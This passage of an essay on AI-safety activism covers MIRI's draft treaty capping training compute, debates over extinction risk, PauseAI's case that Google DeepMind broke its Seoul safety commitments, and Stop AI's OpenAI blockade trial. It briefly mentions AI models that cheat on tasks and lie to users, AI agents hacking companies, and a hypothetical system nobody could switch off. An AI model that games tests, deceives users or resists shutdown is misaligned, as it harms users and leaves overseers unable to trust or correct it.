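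That means states are blamed too. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the *If Anyone Builds It* book's website, would write the fourth step of the argument into law. Under the treaty, AI development that exceeds its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". It would be no defence for a company or government to say it only wanted a better chatbot or intelligence analyst.

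### How a shutdown would work

People have been drafting treaties of this kind since at least November 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Enikos.gr, reporting on the November 2026 protest for a US–China treaty, says that in May MIRI proposed a draft modelled on the NPT. The draft appears to be MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which briefly describes the agreement that Scher and colleagues had published six months earlier.

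The drafters concentrate on chips because software is easy to copy and hide, while advanced AI chips come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML makes. The drafters measure training by the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP, and measure clusters against Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Activity | What the agreement requires |
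|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report on the code and data, approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | The agreement forbids it |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | The agreement forbids it, with possible exceptions for specialised safety or medical uses |
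| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | The owner must move them to a monitored facility |

These limits would also prohibit training well below the frontier. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company could not train a new model at even a tenth of that scale, whereas the six-month letter would have allowed anything up to GPT-4. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues say they set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

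The limit on clusters makes the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university lab might own, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone who wanted to break the main ban would need a bigger cluster, which is harder to hide. But the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a smaller violation would be much easier to get away with.

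Governments would look for hidden chips by combining sales records, power consumption data, satellite and other intelligence, and whistleblower tips. Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, a procedure the drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A new technical body would monitor permitted training runs and could pause one if it found something alarming.

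Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take less than the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. The agreement would therefore restrict work on more efficient training methods and faster AI chips. A university researcher who publishes a way to train models with less computation could break the law without training a large one. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview.

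A government suspected of a violation has five days to respond to an inquiry. Penalties begin with extra monitoring and sanctions, and the last resort is a cyberattack or military strike on the facility. This adds conditions to the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed. Members may use force only in an emergency or after the alternatives have failed, must limit harm to others, and must stop once the dangerous work stops.

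The agreement's Executive Council would review any such attack, but at first the council would have only two members, the United States and China, and would decide unanimously, so it could not condemn an American strike without an American vote. The draft on the book's website would avoid this with a fifteen-member council that mostly decides by majority, though the United States and China would probably find that harder to accept.

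The NPT is a good model for many of these mechanisms, but its record is worrying. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived these failures so far, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive a single failure to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's draft therefore obliges members to assist "reasonable measures" against states outside the agreement, or at least not to impede them. A state that never signed could be attacked for something it never promised not to do. The attackers would have to justify this as self-defence, which depends on how great the danger is.

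Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last, for decades if necessary, until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree about what works. A commenter on LessWrong's *New report* objected that the agreement would also slow practical safety research and so lacks a good exit plan. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up benefits from AI, end the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the present course is worse, even for the risk of abuse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

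They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. But the introduction to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, says that members of both houses of Congress had asked for concrete proposals.

### Whether the authors are too sure

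A campaigner who wants to authorise military strikes needs to be more certain than one who wants a six-month pause. Many critics think Yudkowsky and Soares have not justified their certainty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence but is not. They call its account of doom unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation would count against it. If today's models behave well, a believer can always say that they are too weak to do harm or are hiding their aims.

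This is a good objection to the third step, since nobody could run the experiment and report the result. It is weaker against the second, because evidence that training reliably produced the behaviour developers wanted would undermine the claim that they cannot control a system's aims. Scher and colleagues instead point to models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. That is evidence that the problem is unsolved, although cheating on a programming test is very different from killing everybody.

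Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the answer, since their essay opens by saying that critics accuse them of doing work that threatens to destroy the world. Their argument can still be sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about motives. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, they tell readers to judge how smart machines would behave and to leave aside executives' schemes.

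Amodei makes a similar objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complaining that some of the least sensible voices in the debate of 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". The description fits the TIME essay well. But the complaint is awkward from someone who thinks the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe may be as high as 25 percent, because most people would think quite drastic action justified at those odds. He could reply that his estimate supports careful development and some regulation, and that only near-certainty of death would support an indefinite worldwide ban.

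Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects the premise that the companies are on their way to superintelligence and says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it. If he is right, they are not exposing anyone to this particular danger. People could still condemn executives who believe they might succeed and carry on regardless, just as they could condemn a man who fires what he thinks is a loaded gun into a crowd and finds it empty.

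The authors' tone is partly deliberate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, many people who work on AI safety favour moderate language that keeps governments and companies listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. The reviewer thinks both sides believe what they say. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky defended his bluntness by saying that somebody has to describe what is happening and "see how the world responds".

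MIRI's documents are less absolute than the book's title. The *Summary* calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome", and Scher and colleagues base much of their case on a far lower probability, writing that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

### The case that needs no certainty

In this weaker version, campaigners do not have to show that superintelligence would kill everyone, only that there is a real chance of it. Readers of the TIME essay on the forum LessWrong argued about how low that chance could go. One of them put the risk at about 1 percent and said that Yudkowsky's proposals would then be "deranged". Another answered with a sum:

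0.01 × 8,000,000,000 people = 80,000,000 expected deaths

The Second World War killed about 60 million people. The figure of 80 million is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does, not a forecast of how many will die. Readers who dislike such gambles may think the average understates how bad this one is, especially since it also leaves out everyone who would never be born.

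Scher and colleagues have reason to use a probability higher than 1 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, the same calculation gives 800 million expected deaths.

But a ban may also lead to deaths. Another reader on LessWrong argued that only very advanced AI could end death from ageing, and estimated that between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people would die of it during a thirty-year ban. Suppose a ban would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction, and only deaths among people now alive matter. Using the lower estimate, anyone who sees more than about a 4 percent chance that AI would prevent the deaths from ageing should oppose the ban. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, that threshold rises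 to about 42 percent. The answer depends almost entirely on the risk of extinction and the chance that AI would prevent those deaths, and nobody knows how to measure either.

The most serious objection to this calculation is that the probability in it is a guess. An engineer who says that a bridge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing can point to calculations and to thousands of earlier bridges, while an AI researcher who says 10 percent is reporting a hunch. Multiplying that hunch by eight billion doesn't make it more reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such estimates are "ultimately just researchers' guesses" and may even be nonsense. They reply that an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and that people who cannot calculate the risk of what they are building should not feel reassured. That reply justifies worrying about the risk, but it doesn't support the figure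 of 80 million.

Campaigners can make their case without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, whose author doubts that AI will kill everyone, describes a hypothetical neighbour called Tom who announces that his chemistry experiments might kill everyone in the building. The other residents should call the emergency services without first working out the probability, because Tom has said that he is endangering them and the burden is on him to show that he is not.

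On this version, developers are to blame because they have warned of the danger themselves and have failed to show that it is small. An opponent can answer that Tom's neighbours would lose nothing if he stopped, whereas patients might lose a cure if AI companies did. The neighbours' case also justifies less force than the TIME essay proposed. A strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could also kill hundreds of millions of people, and the probability of that is a guess as well. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 1 percent can support chip tracking and inspections but still refuse to order the airstrike.

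## PauseAI's charge that Google DeepMind broke its safety promises

In 2025 the protest group PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of releasing its best model without keeping the safety commitments Google had signed at a summit in Seoul. This is a much more ordinary charge than endangering humanity. Readers can judge it by checking the commitments against the dates of Google's actions, without guessing how many people AI might kill.

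### The group and its methods

PauseAI formed in 2023 to campaign for a pause in frontier AI development, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Two people attended its first protest in Britain, held that year outside Google DeepMind's London office. One was Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, as Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

PauseAI wants governments to agree on a global pause and set up an international AI safety agency, which would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. A large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system. PauseAI hopes this would reassure countries that fear missing out on the benefits, since they could withhold their consent until the others promised them a share. Governments would enforce the pause by controlling AI chips, as in MIRI's draft treaty.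 PauseAI mostly leaves treaty drafting to MIRI and similar organisations, and instead recruits volunteers, lobbies politicians and organises protests.

PauseAI keeps those protests legal. Its leaders said in 2024 that they were not considering sit-ins or encampments near AI offices for the time being, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). One said they did not feel like the type of person "to lead a movement that isn't completely legal". Some members were more open to sit-ins. When they discussed online whether sit-ins would be too disruptive, one answered, "Probably not." Stop AI, which blockaded OpenAI's offices, also did not consider sit-ins too disruptive.

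### What Google signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 13 May about twenty PauseAI supporters had demonstrated outside the British science ministry, as part of a protest in several countries aimed at the leaders going to Seoul.

The commitments are voluntary and no regulator enforces them. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, four of which are relevant here.

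- Paragraph I: companies will assess the risks of their frontier models, "including before deploying that model or system". They "should" also consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments.
- Paragraph IV: "in the extreme", companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set these thresholds themselves, with advice from governments and others.
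- Paragraph VII: companies will be open about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.
- Paragraph VIII: companies will "explain how, if at all, external actors" help to assess the risks of their models. These outsiders could be governments, academics, campaign groups or members of the public.

Because paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all", a company that gave outsiders no access to its model could comply just by saying so.

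In the opening passage, the companies also affirm some current best practices, including publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do. The text sets no deadline for these reports and does not define deployment.

### A safety report in instalments

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports covering safety evaluations for all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

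On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government's AI institutes had tested it. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, evaluates advanced models for the government, and Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini.

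On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the card was six pages long, while TIME reports eight. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". The card did not mention outside testing.

On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations, which showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. It published further technical reports by the end of June but, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, did not name the testers or say whether governments had taken part in any of these reports.

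### A mock courtroom and a letter

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June and staged a mock courtroom. The safety commitments it accused the company of breaking have no legal force, so no real court could have heard the case. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the event as the group's biggest yet. The group had expected more than 100 people, but Transformer put the crowd at a few dozen.

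PauseAI's volunteers also emailed their members of parliament, which led to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive and published on 29 August. News reports counted 60 signatories, but the published list has 63 names. Only 14 sat in the House of Commons, while 22 were peers or bishops and 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

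The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked it to do three things:

1. Count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. Say, for each release, which government agencies and outside firms were testing the model, and when.

### Google's defence

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks during development, including by the UK institute and other outside testers. The company named three of the other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

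But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after releasing it. Its statement was accurate but misleading, because most people told that a government body checks a product during development will assume it does so before the product's release.

Google's other defence was that the model was experimental. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had told the news site TechCrunch that this was why it lacked a safety report. She said that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would release the model in a limited way, collect feedback, and publish a model card when the finished product came out.

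That policy would be reasonable for a small trial, but days before Doshi explained it, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a carmaker that wanted the public to experiment and give feedback when the brakes failed. The comparison is a little unfair because Google says it had tested the model, though it had not shown anyone the results.

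### Whether Google broke the commitments

| What the companies promised | What Google did | Did Google break the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment (I) | Says it ran internal tests before release | Nobody has shown that it did |
| Consider external evaluations "as appropriate" (I) | Gave the UK institute the model only after release | Probably not, given the wording |
| Report capabilities and limitations publicly (opening passage) | Published a model card after 22 days and detailed evaluations after 34 | It was late, but there was no deadline |
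| Be open about carrying out the commitments (VII) | Published test results but little about outside testing | Arguable, because of the exceptions |
| Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess risks (VIII) | Left out the government's role until August | Yes, on an ordinary reading |

Google could not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was exempt from the commitments. They cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Google was advertising the model as better than its rivals. OpenAI could use this excuse more plausibly when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, which it called "not a frontier model".

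The charge under paragraph I is weak. Without the missing report, outsiders could not check Google's testing, but that does not show that Google did no testing. PauseAI blurred this distinction when it announced the June protest, writing that experts who looked for the report found "No external evaluation". Paragraph I also did not clearly require Google to give its model to the British institute in advance, because the text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States.

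PauseAI has a stronger case on paragraph VIII, which commits Google to disclose who outside the company, if anyone, has tested its models. Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether government institutes had tested the model. Google confirmed the British institute's role to the press only in August, and that role began after the model's release. A lawyer for Google could argue that the paragraph sets no deadline and does not mention individual models, so a general account of how Google works with outsiders would be enough. Google also never promised outside testing, and the model may be perfectly safe. Still, few users would probably agree that Google kept its word, because it took four months to answer a direct question about who had tested the model.

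Google couldn't easily use commercial secrecy as a defense either, because the exception for sensitive information is in paragraph VII and applies to openness about paragraphs I to VI.

PauseAI mostly draws the same distinction, saying that Google violated the "spirit" of the first commitment and "explicitly violated" the eighth. The charge about the eighth stands, though "explicitly" is a bit strong for a promise with no deadline, and Nolan and Kahn had written only that Google was "potentially in violation".

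### A charge that needs no forecast

Readers can judge PauseAI's charge by comparing a promise with the record of what Google did. They don't first have to accept a long argument about superintelligence, as they do before they can assign blame on Yudkowsky and Soares's account. Someone who thinks that AI will never threaten humanity can still agree that Google should have answered the question, which may be one reason politicians from ten or more parties signed the letter. The signatories did cite estimates from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The promise matters more if those estimates are right, but they don't affect whether Google broke it.

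The usual difficulties in assigning blame also mostly don't apply here. Google chose to sign the commitments, knew what was in them, and could have complied with paragraph VIII by writing a few sentences. Competition is hardly an excuse. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that AI companies were under growing pressure to be quicker and to be first. That pressure might explain why Google released the model before finishing the report, but naming its testers would not have let a rival overtake it.

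Google could more fairly complain that other companies had done the same or worse. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report when the letter came out. Miller told TIME that PauseAI was concerned about other companies too, and had focused on Google because Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was close by. By Miller's own account, then, convenience influenced the choice of target, though that doesn't make Google innocent.

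*Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background document for the letter, also says that Google should answer for the failure partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation".

### What keeping the promise would have changed

None of the letter's three requests would limit training. If Google had published a complete safety report on 25 March and named every tester, PauseAI would have had no complaint, but Google would still have trained the same model and started on the next one. A report published at release also comes too late for any danger that arises while a company is training a model or using it internally.

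PauseAI is open about the gap between this charge and its wider aims. Before the June protest, it wrote that its ultimate goal was a moratorium, and that today's models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction". The protest was about precedent. If companies can ignore their commitments while the risks are low, PauseAI asked, how will anyone hold them to account when AI could threaten human existence? This is a sensible worry, but a company that is careless about publishing reports might still take care to prevent catastrophes.

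Only paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments could have stopped Google from building a model, and PauseAI did not accuse Google of breaking that paragraph. To make that accusation, PauseAI would have had to show that the model's risks exceeded Google's own thresholds, returning to the arguments about risk that its simpler charge avoids. A developer can also withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause.

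Accusing companies of breaking promises may also lead them to promise less. PauseAI could not have made this charge against a developer that had signed nothing in Seoul. Laws would avoid this problem because they apply whether or not companies agree to them. Miller reached a similar conclusion, telling TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation".

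### What followed the letter

The letter's clearest result was Google's answer to TIME. When an earlier press enquiry asked whether Google had shared the model with governments for testing, the company did not address the question, but it did when TIME was preparing to report on the letter. Google also named three testers, which met part of the letter's third request, though only for one model.

PauseAI UK suggests that the letter achieved more, pointing out that a couple of months later Google gave the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it. But the only evidence it offers that the letter caused this is the order of events. Google had worked with the institute on earlier models, so it may have been planning to do this anyway. Journalists had also been asking about government testing since April, months before the letter.

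Through the letter, PauseAI UK gained political allies. In December 2025 the group helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber, and several of the MPs who had signed the letter spoke. It had less success with the government. Peter Kyle, who became the minister responsible for technology, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but in February 2026 Miller complained that there had been "no new legislation, not even a consultation".

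Hassabis later asked for more oversight than the letter did. In July 2026 he called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### The London marches of 2026

PauseAI UK's next big protest, on 28 February 2026, targeted several companies. The marchers went from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer also reported about 300 at the peak. A co-organiser, Pull the Plug, claimed 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, the journalist Lloyd Evans (2026) reports seeing only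 100 at the opening rally, but others may have joined later.

The marchers asked the chief executives of leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. This time PauseAI treated Hassabis as a good example, because he had already said he would support one in principle. It wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. It also asked the British government to do more to protect people.

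Pull the Plug is more concerned with the harm that AI already does, so the marchers made quite different accusations. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators complained that AI companies were scraping their work, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Others worried about data centres and their water use. The organisers had brought together the two camps that quarrelled over the March 2023 letter, but a company could satisfy one camp and do nothing for the other, for example by paying every illustrator while continuing to train larger models.

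Support for PauseAI UK grew in September after news of AI agents hacking companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, Foot reported, and the group protested outside the prime minister's office in Downing Street.

It returned there on 21 November with a march from the BBC's offices in central London. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the turnout at "hundreds", which is too vague to show whether the protest had grown since February. The marchers carried signs such as "Just don't build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches people at all tasks).

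The speakers called on the government to prepare stricter rules, according to Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Some marchers wanted more. One, a 33-year-old who gave his name only as Chris, called for an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems until people could do it safely, Yeni Şafak reported.

Pull the Plug announced its own march for 5 December, also starting at the BBC. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and data centres, and does not mention extinction or a pause.

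## The Stop AI blockade of OpenAI and the trial that followed

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in the older group PauseAI. They split from it because they wanted it to take up civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, says in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she "kicked them out".

The two started Stop AI in 2024. It consists mostly of a few people who once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. Another member, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years.

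In Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), Matthew Hall, the group's interim leader in late 2025, described its demand as "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence". Kirchner argued that the ban should be permanent because there is "no way to prove that something smarter than us will stay safe forever". That standard leads almost automatically to a permanent ban, because nobody can prove that anything will stay safe forever. People who would accept strong evidence of safety are closer to MIRI, which wants a halt that might last for decades but could end.

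A company could also satisfy Stop AI's demand only by giving up its main project, whereas Google could have met most of PauseAI's complaint by writing a few sentences about who had tested its model.

### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. That day he gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and use its resources to end the AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives.

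Reichstadter called on Anthropic's "management, directors and employees to immediately stop their reckless actions" in a public statement that a LessWrong user copied into *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*. He told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that AI companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives".

This is a charge of recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk. Reichstadter had some evidence of that awareness, since Amodei had signed the extinction statement of May 2023. But Reichstadter extended the charge to everyone who works at Anthropic. A researcher who designs training runs knows about the danger and could refuse to do the work. A payroll clerk contributes very little to the risk and may never have thought about it, though Reichstadter could answer that the clerk can also resign.

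Perhaps he meant to appeal to the employees' consciences more than to condemn them. He told a fellow hunger striker the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

Anthropic was a surprising target, because many people who worry about AI consider it more careful than its rivals. One commenter on the LessWrong post agreed that the choice was surprising but thought it might still be a good one, because Stop AI had already got into trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic had more employees who cared about safety and might argue among themselves about the protest. The commenter also thought Amodei had warned about AI so publicly that he would look inconsistent if his company mistreated a man repeating the warning.

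Two other men began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's office in London. One of them, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, asked the company to pause development if its competitors did the same. He ended his strike on medical advice after fainting.

Reichstadter said he ended his hunger strike after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had not responded, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. A chief executive has a sensible reason not to meet people who starve themselves to get a meeting, since others might try it. Amodei could still have explained himself in writing, though Reichstadter had told Wilkins that he wanted to hear the explanation "to my face".

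### The chained doors

By then Reichstadter was facing charges over his protests at OpenAI, where members of Stop AI had repeatedly blocked the doors between October 2024 and February 2025. The blockade that led to a trial took place on Saturday, 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed.

"We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action," Reichstadter said, "to stop an imminent threat to our lives". Then, as KQED's reporter watched, he put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that OpenAI should not exist if it was trying to build something "that they admit could kill us all". The protesters, including Kaufmyn, then sat down in front of the door.

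Someone at OpenAI called 911. The police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

Kaufmyn, Kirchner and Reichstadter readily admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business. They wanted a trial for the publicity, and Stop AI predicted that "a jury of normal people" would consider the threat of extinction for the first time in history. For that to happen, they needed a defence that made the threat relevant to the case.

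### Whether necessity could excuse the blockade

A defendant who pleads necessity admits the act and claims that she did it to prevent something worse. Under California's standard jury instruction on the defence, she must prove that each of these things is more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
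3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and a reasonable person in her position would have believed it too.

A defendant must also not have substantially contributed to the emergency. Kaufmyn would have had no trouble meeting this requirement, but the others were harder to meet.

Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". That is a long time for an emergency, which usually involves immediate danger, as when someone smashes a car window to free a child from the heat. The protesters' best reply is that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come well before the disaster. If OpenAI trained a system that nobody could switch off, a blockade on the day it started killing people would be too late. Reichstadter argued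 similarly that the companies were pushing everyone towards a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". But if nobody knows, there was no particular reason to act that Saturday rather than a week earlier or a year later.

The police offered Kaufmyn a legal alternative, the sidewalk. She could fairly reply that protesting there would not have stopped OpenAI. But there were also lawful ways of trying to stop it. PauseAI was lobbying politicians, and in November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company to freeze frontier development, as Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs*. One can fairly question whether such methods are adequate, since more than 30,000 people had signed the March 2023 letter and no company had paused because of it. Still, the failure of lawful protest supports Kaufmyn's case only if a blockade was likely to work better.

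The comparison of harms is a weaker point for her than it looks, because the instruction compares the danger the act created with the danger it avoided. OpenAI lost very little when protesters blocked the door of a closed office. Human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, but the blockade did hardly anything to avoid it. Blocking the door did not stop OpenAI from training its models, and the police soon cut the chain. A blockade that had stopped a training run would have had a better claim to necessity, but it would also have been a much more serious offence.

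Reichstadter thought the blockades had worked in another way, by getting "attention around the world". They may have, and that attention might eventually lead governments to act. But in that case the blockades were a way of persuading people, and there are many lawful ways to do that.

Nobody seems to have doubted that Kaufmyn's belief was sincere. She was willing to risk up to a year in jail, and she had evidence that her fear was reasonable. Members of Stop AI often cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20 percent. However, under the instruction, the test is whether a reasonable person would have thought the *act* necessary. A juror could share her fear of extinction and still think it unreasonable to expect that chaining a door would prevent it.

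The developers' argument from competition has the same structure as her defence, because they too claim to be preventing something worse. If they had to meet the same requirements, they would need to show that they had no adequate alternative, such as promising to stop if the others did, and that they had not substantially contributed to the emergency. A company near the front of the race would find the second requirement very difficult to meet.

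### Altman's warnings as evidence

On the morning her trial opened, Kaufmyn cited among her reasons for the blockade Sam Altman's statement that the worst outcome of AI development is "lights out for all of us". The defense wanted him to testify. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office handed him a subpoena while he was onstage at a theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The office had already tried to deliver it at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

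Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena, and it did in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to issue another when the trial opened. She said it would be "more than appropriate" for Altman to testify if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

His warnings were relevant to the fourth requirement. An executive has strong commercial reasons to play down the dangers of his product, so a member of the public can reasonably take him seriously when he says it might kill everyone. But describing a worst case does not establish how likely it is, and Altman might have told the jury that he thought the chance was small and the benefits worth the risk. Kaufmyn's lawyer would then have called the other side's best-known advocate as a witness.

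Reichstadter said that Altman had received the subpoena so that he would "testify to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". That would turn the recklessness charge into an admission by Altman himself, but the necessity defence doesn't require one. Someone who breaks into a mountain hut to escape a blizzard can plead necessity without proving that anyone was to blame for the weather. Even if Altman had testified and the jury had acquitted Kaufmyn, it would not have found Altman guilty of anything.

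### The conviction and sentence

The court postponed the case several times, and only Kaufmyn stood trial when it began in 2026. Kirchner had disappeared. Police had arrested Reichstadter again in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI, but he was free by the time her trial opened, and he spoke at a press conference outside City Hall.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its 2023 letter, testified for her. He argued that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to give rigorous guarantees of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity': First Person Jailed for Anti-AI Protest*. His argument bears on whether the danger is real, but it does not make a blockade necessary.

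In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count, but the other three convictions stood. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said he dismissed it "because of first amendment issues", as Gazetteer SF reports in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Presumably Begert saw a danger of punishing protected speech or assembly.

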